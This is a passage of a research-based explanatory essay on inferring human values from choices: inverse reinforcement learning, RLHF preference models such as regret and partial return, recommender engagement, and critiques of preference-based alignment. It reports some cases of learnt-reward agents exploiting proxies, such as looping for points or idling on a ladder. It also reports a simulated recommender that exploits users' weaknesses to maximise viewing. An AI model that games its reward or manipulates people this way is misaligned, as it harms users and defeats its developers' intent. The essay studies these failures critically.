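Mistakes can also help an observer who understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who cares less about speed merges. An observer trying to distinguish four possible sets of preferences gained about half the information she needed from a driver who planned three steps ahead, and almost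 none from one who planned seven.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small random environments. They tried several kinds of irrationality, including optimism, impatience and noise, and all but one could make an agent's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In the same way, the noisy commuter's occasional mistakes revealed more than perfect choices would have.

The observer has to know how the agent is irrational. In one of their grids, an agent can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one by a detour. A short-sighted agent takes the nearby reward because it never considers the other. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the agent must value the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one. In their tests, wrongly assuming noisy rationality could leave the observer worse off than if she had kept her original guesses. Knowing the kind of bias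 but not its strength was often enough to do much better.

This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it takes the planner as known. Chan and colleagues also couldn't easily have tested it on people, because checking an inference about someone's rewards requires knowing the true rewards. An experimenter would have to infer those from behaviour or from reports that may themselves be biased.

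### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human decisions is exactly right, and a good fit is little evidence that a model's errors don't matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that noisy rationality can account for any policy that takes every action at least occasionally. An observer who wrongly assumes the agent is noisily rational will still get a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's own.

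Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts the future, or about where its actions lead, she may infer a reward function that ranks policies very differently from the true one. A wrong noise level, as before, only rescales the payoffs.

Even a small error about the commuter's discount can matter. Suppose he multiplies payoffs one step away by 0.9, but the observer thinks he uses 0.91. Under her assumption, payoffs that fit his behaviour can include 910 extra points for reaching the station and 1,000 fewer for whatever he does next, because 0.91 × 1,000 is 910 and the two changes cancel. But he counts the later loss as only 900, which leaves a bonus of 10 for going to the station, more than the whole trip to work is worth to him. However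 small her error, a large enough shift of this kind could make the bonus any size.

An observer who ruled out such huge cancelling payoffs would be safer, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results. Villin and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by restricting the errors instead. They assume that the demonstrator acts in every environment as if pursuing a reward close to the true one. This assumption covers someone slightly mistaken about a task's goal, but there is no reason to expect it to cover Alice and the doughnuts.

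Beliefs remain especially hard to account for. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both groups assume that people choose optimally given their beliefs. In one of the survey's examples, a reader decides whether to pay for the next episode of a serial. The decision depends on what the reader expects to happen in the episode, and it isn't clear how anyone could specify or estimate those expectations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* makes the related point that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, which leaves its actions in new conditions uncertain.

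Imperfect models can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learnt people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Drivers' beliefs and habits surely don't fit the model exactly, but recommending a route requires much less than a full account of what drivers value.

People's beliefs also change as they learn, but most methods assume a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer an agent's preferences while it is still learning. Once Ernie discovers the steps, he will start climbing the tall box for the banana, and an observer who doesn't allow for learning may conclude that he has come to like bananas more.

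## What do people's comparisons measure when they are used to train AI?

Developers of AI systems often ask people to judge behaviour instead of watching how people behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game or a chatbot's reply to a message, and says which is better. Developers fit a reward function to many such answers, then train the AI system to collect as much of that reward as it can.

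The program needs an assumption about how people's answers depend on what they value. The usual one is that people add up the rewards within each stretch and tend to prefer the larger total:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σr₁ − Σr₂)))

Here Σr₁ is the sum of the payoffs in the first stretch and Σr₂ is the sum in the second. Researchers call each sum a partial return, because it leaves out whatever comes after the stretch ends. The formula is noisy rationality again, with two options and κ = 1. The program searches for the reward function that makes people's actual answers most likely.

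That omission can change which clip a judge prefers. Suppose a judge who knows the commuter's original payoffs sees him take the train in one clip and stay at home in the other. The payoff is −1 for the train ride and 0 for staying, so a judge who went by partial return would prefer the train only 27% of the time. Most people would surely say that he should take the train, because it gets him to work.

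### Judging the decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions. They call this shortfall regret. When every action has a certain result, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (Σr + V(end))

V(start) is the most the agent could have gained from where it began, and V(end) is the most it can still gain from where it stopped. Regret also equals minus the sum of the advantages of the agent's actions, so it is zero if every action was the best available. The probability of each answer follows the same formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the partial return. Taking the train has a regret of 0 and staying at home has a regret of 8, so a judge who compares them by regret prefers the train about 99.97% of the time.

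In the researchers' main example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two paths of two steps both have a partial return of −2, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. Suppose both start five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5. The path towards the goal ends three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A judge who compares the paths by partial return is indifferent between them, while one who compares them by regret prefers the path towards the goal 98% of the time.

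Luck also separates the two accounts. By partial return, buying a lottery ticket looks excellent if the ticket wins. The sum of advantages counts the purchase as a mistake whatever the draw, provided the ticket was a bad bet. (The formula with V(end) would credit the buyer with the win, so it gives the regret of the decision only when nothing is left to chance.)

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The participants learnt a game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Each move subtracts 1, or 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The participants practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long.

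The researchers recruited 143 people, then excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. The researchers used some of the answers to set the scale of the rewards and tested each account on the rest. The table shows the average loss, which is lower for better predictions, and the typical probability each account assigned to the answer people chose.

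| Account of the answers | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, each with its own weight | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. The last account predicts them best. Its weights show that people cared almost as much about where a path ended as about the points along the way, but gave the starting position only about half the weight it would have under regret.

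When the program had about 18 to 90 answers to learn from, a reward function fitted using regret also produced near-optimal driving more often than one fitted using partial return. With about 180 or more answers, both always produced near-optimal driving.

That near-tie depended on extra data the researchers collected to help the partial-return method. With only the first 1,437 answers, that method scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best driving scores 1. The regret method scored 0.999. In the first batch, the paths in each pair had the same number of moves before the game ended, so adding a fixed amount to the payoff of every move changed no comparison. Those comparisons therefore couldn't show whether a move earns or costs points, and if moves seem to earn points, the best plan is never to arrive. The extra pairs could show this because they included some in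 which one path finished the game sooner.

This is fairly good evidence against partial return, at least for this game. It is weaker evidence for regret, since participants had learnt the rewards in advance and only about a third of them were kept in the study. The regret account assumes that judges can tell good decisions from bad ones. The researchers made the best route hard to find from most positions, so the game was a somewhat unfavourable test of that account.

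### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people judge by regret, a program designed on the assumption that they add up rewards learns an approximation of the advantage, which its developers call a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the program is only fitted to find numbers that reproduce people's answers when added up along each path. If the answers follow regret, the advantages are such numbers.

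The commuter's advantages are the payoffs the observer got by setting v to zero everywhere: 0 for taking the train and for walking to work, −8 for staying at home, and −9 for stopping at the station. Someone who took these numbers as measures of what the commuter likes would conclude that he is indifferent to work and hates being at home.

Even so, a program that uses the exact advantages as its rewards will behave perfectly in the same environment, because using them this way is potential shaping with the value function as the potential. A plan's rewards can't add up to more than 0, and they reach 0 only if the plan takes a best action at every step.

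However, the program learns only approximate advantages. In the task where each step costs 1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so going back and forth loses 2. Suppose the fitted numbers are all 1.5 too high, which makes no difference to comparisons between paths of equal length. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away loses only 0.5, so the program can gain points forever by going back and forth, like the badly rewarded bicycle. If the numbers are too low, the program will end a task that it should have continued.

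To see how often this matters, Knox and colleagues used simulated judges who answered by regret in 90 small grids. They compared a program that treated the fitted numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the difference was in the direction the researchers had predicted, based on whether any loop had a positive total. In the other two, both programs were close to optimal. Mistaking the numbers for rewards was therefore usually harmless in these grids, which may help explain why RLHF has worked well despite a doubtful assumption.

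Including stretches that continue past the end of the task, where payoffs are 0, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Taking the action with the highest fitted number avoids the problem altogether, because adding the same amount to every action doesn't change which is highest. It also means the program doesn't have to plan. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues used the regret account to derive another method, contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from people's comparisons without learning a reward function.

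### What carries over to a new setting

These shortcuts work only in the setting that people judged, for the same reason that the commuter's recorded payoffs misled the observer once his train was rerouted. To drive well in a town where the destination is somewhere else, the van needs the values of the outcomes, 50 for arriving and −50 for hitting a sheep, and a list of good moves in the first town doesn't include them.

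More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help the observer identify the rewards. A judge who goes by regret gives the same answers under any two reward functions with the same advantages, so one number for every state remains undetermined, as it did when the observer watched a noisy agent. Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that regret-based answers are enough to identify the best policies, which is a weaker result than identifying the rewards.

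Comparisons based on partial return can fail to show even which choice is better. In one example, an agent can take a safe payoff of 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A judge who ranks outcomes by partial return without error puts winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A judge who goes by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even when shown a case where it lost.

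Knox and colleagues also took the rewards learnt from people's answers and tested them on 100 new maps. The regret method did as well as the partial-return method or better, depending on how many answers the program had. It searches for a reward function whose best plans would account for people's answers, rather than recording advantages as rewards, and to do this it needs to know where each action leads. The researchers also told the program which six features of the game could affect the reward, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of them. The learnt rewards could carry over to new maps because features such as sheep were the same on every map. Nobody can supply such a short and complete list of features for people's values.

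### Scores for chatbot replies

Developers have used comparisons between replies to train many language models, including the early ChatGPT and Llama 2. A program scores each reply, and the developers train the model to produce replies with high scores. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, each reply is treated as a complete task, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. They find this odd for a conversation, where a reply affects what the user says next.

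Their 2023 paper interprets the score differently but leaves the procedure unchanged. If people judge replies by regret, the score is an advantage, which already accounts for what the reply is likely to lead to. Suppose a chatbot asks a user which country they live in before answering a question about tax. The chatbot's question is worth little to the user in itself, but a judge may prefer it to a hasty answer because it will lead to a better one. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then sensible, even though the training ignores later turns.

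What the scores mean matters when developers train a model on whole conversations. Comparing replies to the same message shows only how much better one is than another, so the general level of the scores is arbitrary. If developers add up the scores of all the model's replies, as they would with rewards, the model can raise its total by prolonging the conversation when most scores happen to be positive, or by cutting it short when most are negative. Knox and colleagues recommend fitting a reward function by regret for such training, but acknowledge that the calculations are difficult for large language models.

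They support this reading with an argument about the algorithms, not an experiment on chatbots. People who compared paths for a van may not judge conversations the same way.

### When the judge is mistaken

A judge who looks ahead may be wrong about what will happen. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that the regret method assumes the judge knows how the environment works. They describe someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a path that goes left. The left edge is actually a dead end. A program that models the edge correctly, and assumes she does too, will infer that she values something there.

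They suggest that people judge a path by the rewards along it plus whatever they expect to follow, rightly or wrongly:

score = Σr + V(end)

V now stands for the judge's own expectations, and the program fits it separately from the rewards. In a simulation, two judges both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 25-square grid, but one thought the robot could pass through walls. The program inferred the same goal from both sets of answers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the rewards ran from 0 to 1. It learnt faster when both paths in a pair ended in the same place, because the judge's expectations then cancelled out.

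Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the starting point, so the answers can be more informative. Suppose a judge compares taking the train to the station with already being there. Under the commuter's original payoffs, the scores are −1 + 9 = 8 and 9, so being there is slightly better. Under the shifted payoffs, the scores are 7 + 1 = 8 and 1, so taking the train is much better. A judge who uses regret would be indifferent in both cases, since neither option involves a mistake.

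In the delivery game, people gave the starting point about half the weight that regret requires, which puts them roughly midway between regret and Marklund and Van Roy's proposal, which ignores the starting point. Knox and colleagues also tried a method that ignored it, and regret did as well or better. But they used the true values of the end points, not the participants' beliefs about them, so they didn't fully test the proposal. The simulation didn't either, because its judges followed the proposed formula exactly.

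A program can also learn value in place of reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that if judges compare single steps from the same state, and a program attaches rewards only to states, the program learns the judges' value function, up to a constant. This can do much more harm than learning the exact advantage, because a state on the way to a goal has a high value however long the agent stays in it.

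Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. An agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of 20, then returns to the waiting state. Suppose each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in 15. An agent that keeps moving gets an average reward of about 1.1 per step. An agent that uses the value function as its reward stops in the middle state and gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Staying there has a negative advantage, so an agent rewarded with the exact advantage would move on. Marklund and colleagues show that mixing even a small amount of the value function into the reward can have this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

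Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a learnt reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

### Changing how people answer

Developers could try to influence how people answer so that their answers match a chosen formula, rather than look for a formula that fits the answers they already give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They taught everyone the same rewards, then tried to move some people's answers towards partial return and others' towards regret.

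| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the partial return or regret of each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work it out, then tested them in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly |

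Showing the numbers isn't practical, because it requires knowing the rewards the program is supposed to learn. Training is more realistic, but regret takes effort to calculate, and the researchers suspect that learning to do this and then learning a second game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement: in the new game, the answers of people with no special training already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

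The simplest change was to reword the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage answers based on regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. In most of the experiments, programs also learnt better rewards from the altered answers. The exception was training people in partial return within the same game, where the learnt rewards led to worse driving than the control group's. The groups were small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

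Two people with the same values may give different answers because they understood the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both about outcomes and about decisions. Someone asked about outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing, and someone asked about decisions would say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A program that knew which question each person had answered could learn from both answers.

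## What goes wrong when an AI system takes choices for values?

Suppose someone gives Ernie a robot that can reach any shelf and fetch things without any effort from him. The last time he chose for himself, he took the watermelon, which was the right choice because he would have had to climb the tall box to get the banana. A robot trained to repeat his latest choice will bring him watermelon, which is worth 7 to him, even though it could bring the banana, worth 10, or the mango he could never reach, worth 20.

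People usually want a helper because it lowers their costs or lets them do things they couldn't do before, and both changes make their old choices a worse guide. A helper that removes the climbs only needs to know how Ernie ranks the treats. His choice with both treats on the short box shows that he ranks the banana above the watermelon, but nothing he has done shows where the mango ranks. A robot that can only lower the cost of the tall box from 6 to 2 needs to know more, because it should help him up only if the banana is worth at least 1 more to him than the watermelon. His two choices showed that the difference is between 0 and 5, so the robot can't tell from them whether to help.

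Copying a person's choices is good enough when those choices weren't mistakes and the helper leaves the costs and options roughly as they were. For example, software can keep buying the commuter's usual ticket every morning until the line is rerouted.

### Copying job applications

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well copying works in software that recommends vacancies to French job seekers. The software saves people time searching, but they still have to write applications and risk rejection, so most of their costs stay the same.

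In the researchers' model, the value of applying for a job is proportional to

p × (U − U*)

Here p is the chance of getting the job, U is how good the job would be, and U* is how good a job must be to be worth applying for at those odds. People apply whenever the bracket is positive, so an application shows that applying was worthwhile, but not how worthwhile. If the bracket is the same for two jobs, a person is equally likely to apply for either, but applying for one with a 50% chance of success is worth ten times as much to her as applying for one with a 5% chance.

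In two experiments, in 2022 and 2023, almost 50,000 job seekers each received a list of ten vacancies. The second experiment compared six ways of choosing them. One matched vacancies to the criteria people had given when they registered, such as occupation and minimum wage. Another predicted which vacancies they would apply for, and a third combined their criteria with predicted applications and predicted hires. People applied about twice as often to vacancies chosen by the second or third method as to those chosen by the first. The researchers estimated that, in value to job seekers, the third method came very close to the best possible ranking and the second was only slightly behind.

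Copying applications therefore left people only slightly worse off here. Too few of them were hired to compare the methods by hiring outcomes, so this conclusion relies on the model, which assumes that people know their chances. Bied and colleagues also warn that copying might do much worse where recommendations have a stronger effect on what people apply for.

### When a click costs almost nothing

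Accepting a cost shows only that someone values the reward at least that much, so watching one more free video reveals very little about how much they value it. It reveals even less if they watched on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare social media companies to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

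In their model, a user has a patient side that decides whether to visit a site and an impulsive side that sometimes keeps her there. Each video is worth *v* to her on average until she has had enough, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the video tempts her into watching another whether she wants to or not. On average, a visit gives

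utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the time before she has had enough, and the second covers the time after that, when she gains nothing and keeps losing W. The table shows what happens if *v* is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
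| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Extremely tempting | 0.8 | 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, visits get longer until their utility falls below zero, as in the last row. Her patient side then stops visiting at all, so the 24 videos are what she would watch if she did visit. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that they want whatever they watch.

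Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising viewing is nearly optimal for users if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. Without the second condition, a company might favour a long series of instructional videos over a short one that would have been enough.

The model is built on the assumption that the patient side's preferences are the real ones, but someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might disagree. It also doesn't show how often people regret what they watch. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a gap between choices and values on Twitter. The company's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm chose their tweets by predicted engagement than when they saw the latest tweets from accounts they followed.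 In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that each method would have shown to each of 806 users, mixed the two sets, and asked the users about every tweet. The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
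| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |

In the study, engagement was a bad guide to which political tweets users wanted. But users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the study doesn't support the same conclusion about everything people want.

A recommender can also treat a passing influence as a lasting taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to do social good. The recommender learnt from users' responses to the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

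### Giving people what they say they want

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets collected for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. Each user had only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include.

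*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggests that this side effect isn't inevitable. Young adults in the study arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did, yet exposed them to opposing views about as much.

Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users, who followed news pages that were more partisan and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. The researchers showed one group a menu of popular news pages to follow or unfollow with a single click, and 71% changed at least one. Giving another group information about the pages' reliability, without the menu, had no detectable effect. The menu moved people's choices closer to their stated preferences, and four weeks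 later those who had used it reported more trust in and satisfaction with the news they saw on Facebook. Someone who inferred these users' values from the pages they originally followed would have been misled, either because changing the pages took a small effort or because many users had never thought about it.

Smaller changes to how researchers ask people what they want can matter too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the ordinary one 29% of the time. People who filled in a structured form showed no clear preference for the feed it produced.

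Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that occasionally asks people, within their feed of YouTube's short videos, whether they want more of the same, then adjusts what they see. In a ten-day trial, users wanted to see 49% of the videos they were shown, against 20% for a comparison group who had to start any adjustment themselves. Only 15 people took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

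What users want may also differ from what is good for society. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of thousands of people for six months using the researchers' own criteria, such as favouring posts that bridge political divides. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell slightly, but people reported slightly fewer good experiences.

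### Which costs should a helper remove?

Ernie would be happy to avoid the climb, and most of the Facebook users seem to have welcomed an easier way to change their news pages. But an agent may not want to be rid of every cost. Suppose the mango is within Ernie's reach but belongs to Grover. It is worth 20 to Ernie, but he minds stealing so much that taking it would cost him 25, so he leaves it alone. He would also leave it alone if it were his own but getting it required a climb that cost 25, and the formula gives −5 in both cases.

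A helpful robot would fetch the mango from the top of the climb, but it shouldn't steal Grover's. The climb is an obstacle between Ernie and something he wants, whereas he is reluctant to steal because he also wants Grover to keep what belongs to him. If a robot took Grover's mango while Ernie was asleep, it would spare Ernie the unpleasantness of stealing, but Grover would still lose the mango, which is what Ernie wanted to avoid.

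Watching Ernie under different conditions can help to show whether the climb or the theft put him off. If he takes the mango as soon as Grover offers it to him, it was the theft. But someone still has to decide that a robot may remove climbs and may not work around scruples, and no record of his choices contains that decision.

One way to decide whether to remove a cost is to ask whether the person would lose anything they care about without it. A railing beside a deep trench removes the danger, but a pill that removed only the fear would make people more likely to fall in. Some costs are harder to separate from their benefits. A student may find an essay tedious to write, but if software writes it for her, she loses the practice.

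People also inconvenience themselves on purpose. Beth walked the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, and a navigation app that sent her the shorter way would spoil her plan. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about reminders to take a break, which are worth little in themselves but can leave users better off when added to a very tempting feed.

Checking whether people are pleased afterwards, as the Facebook users were, isn't enough. Ernie might be delighted with a mango if he never found out it was stolen. A helper can also change what people want, as happens with adaptive preferences, and they may then be pleased with something they would have refused before.

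### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences at all?

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the trouble lies in relying so heavily on preferences. Alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in line with human values, and they argue that most work on it assumes at least two of these claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
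- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Against the first claim, they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a utility function leaves out. The 25 in Ernie's case represents how strongly he objects to taking the mango, but not his reason, which is that the mango is Grover's. They also argue that some values can't be measured on one scale. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, even after the law firm offers slightly more money. If the two careers had been equal in utility, any rise in pay would have made law the better choice.

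They argue against the second that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They object to the third because people's preferences change and can conflict from one situation to another, so it is unclear which ones an AI system should satisfy. They object to the fourth because adding up preferences may not reflect what is good for people or what they could accept.

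They propose that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone affected have a say in them. By the standards of a good assistant, Ernie's robot should get things down from high shelves but not steal.

A defender of preferences could reply that Ernie's scruples are preferences too, since on Hausman's definition everything that matters to Ernie already affects how he ranks his plans. This reply works if Ernie minds stealing, but if he had no scruples, he would prefer the theft, all things considered. The defender could then add Grover's preferences to the calculation. But if Grover hardly cares for mangoes, the theft may still rank higher overall, and most people would think the robot should leave his mango alone.

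People choose standards partly by what they prefer, so preferences still play a role. But judging that a rule is fair is different from wanting the outcome it produces. Ernie can accept a rule against theft and still wish he had the mango.

The reply I find most persuasive is more limited.

A good assistant still has to find out whether Ernie would like the banana or the mango, because no standard for assistants specifies which he prefers. Tan and colleagues themselves accept learning rewards from people for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Standards can limit what an assistant does for someone, but the assistant also needs to know what that person wants within those limits.

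### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

To infer people's wants from their actions, an observer has to know how they make mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI system could use the same knowledge to exploit people.

They simulated a program that picks one video a day from 1,000 for each user. Five features of a video concern things the user enjoys, such as its genre and story, and five concern tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

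exp(−d² − t²)

where *d* is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and *t* is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only *d* affects what the video is worth to the user, which is 10 − 100d² compared with doing something else.

| How the program picks videos | Watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to be watched, knowing tastes and weaknesses | 77% | about −2.4 |
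| Closest to the user's tastes | 46% | about +3 |

Other programs were also built to get videos watched but started with less information. One that initially had information only about users' tastes did the least harm at first, then did more as it learnt their weaknesses. Another started with information only about their weaknesses and was the most harmful at first, but improved as it learnt their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases and using them to infer values from behaviour.

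The simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it, since the researchers chose how well the tricks work. The harm also depends on the program's goal, because exploiting users' weaknesses wouldn't help a program that aimed to pick what they value. The advice is also hard to follow, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that nobody can learn values from behaviour without assumptions about how people err, and people's answers to questions can be biased too.

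### Asking, combining and staying uncertain

Asking people what they want works best when the question matches what the helper can change. The French job seekers' stated criteria produced the worst recommendations on most measures, partly because they left out the chance of success. The vacancies that best matched those criteria typically offered an estimated 2% chance of being hired, against 6% for vacancies chosen on the basis of predicted hires. Software can't make employers more willing to hire, so it has to take those odds into account. Ernie's robot can reach every shelf, so it needs an answer that ignores the climb.

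People also tire of answering. In the trial of Compass, participants who had to revise their preferences on their own initiative did so an average of 0.14 times in ten days, compared with 11.5 times for those prompted by the extension. People's answers also depend on how they interpret the question, as with the comparisons used to train AI systems.

Combining survey answers with behaviour lets a company learn more from a few answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies use surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide. In their model, beyond a certain length, longer visits are more satisfying if users' interest tends to outlast temptation (*q* is greater than *p*), and less satisfying if temptation tends to outlast interest. A company that found the second pattern could rely less on viewing time. But when answers and behaviour conflict, the data don't show which to trust.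 Someone who asks for documentaries and watches football may be giving in to temptation, or may like the idea of documentaries more than watching them.

A helper can also stay uncertain and ask only when the answer is likely to matter. After Ernie's two choices, the observer who allowed for costs thought there was a 3% chance that he liked the watermelon better than the banana. In that case, the watermelon was worth 3 more to him. If the robot brings the banana without asking, Ernie loses 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 on average. If a question would bother him by more than that, say 0.5, the robot shouldn't ask.

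The mango is different. Suppose the robot's designers think the mango is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing to him, and know that the banana is worth 10. If the robot doesn't ask, he gets an average value of 10 whichever fruit it brings. If it asks first, he gets the mango when he wants it and the banana otherwise, which averages 15, or 14.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the bother of the question.

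This works only if the truth is among the possibilities the designers allow for. If they assumed Ernie could have had the mango all along, they would take the fact that he never went near it as strong evidence that he didn't want it, and the robot would bring him the banana without asking.

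## Can an AI model's own values be read from its choices?

Ernie's robot has to work out what he values from what he does. Researchers now try to infer the values of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, from the models' choices. These models make or recommend more and more decisions, and they have to weigh outcomes in ways their developers may never have specified. Here, a model's "preferences" are its tendencies to choose some options over others. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything and whether preferences are mental states.

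### What a diagnosis reveals

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how models weigh medical mistakes. They described a patient to a model and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. Separately, they gave the model the same description and asked for a diagnosis, which it could defer by answering that it couldn't decide.

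Suppose the penalty is 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. The model should pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty, which depends on the probability it assigns to the illness.

| Chance of illness | Say "ill" | Say "not ill" | Defer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Not ill |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 70% | 0.30 | 2.80 | 0.50 | Ill |

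With these costs, the model should switch from "not ill" to deferring at 12.5%, and from deferring to "ill" at 50%. An observer can therefore infer the costs from where a model switches. Yamin and colleagues did this by assuming noisy rationality and searching for the costs that made the model's decisions most likely. Because they didn't know how noisy the models were, they could recover only ratios, such as the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm.

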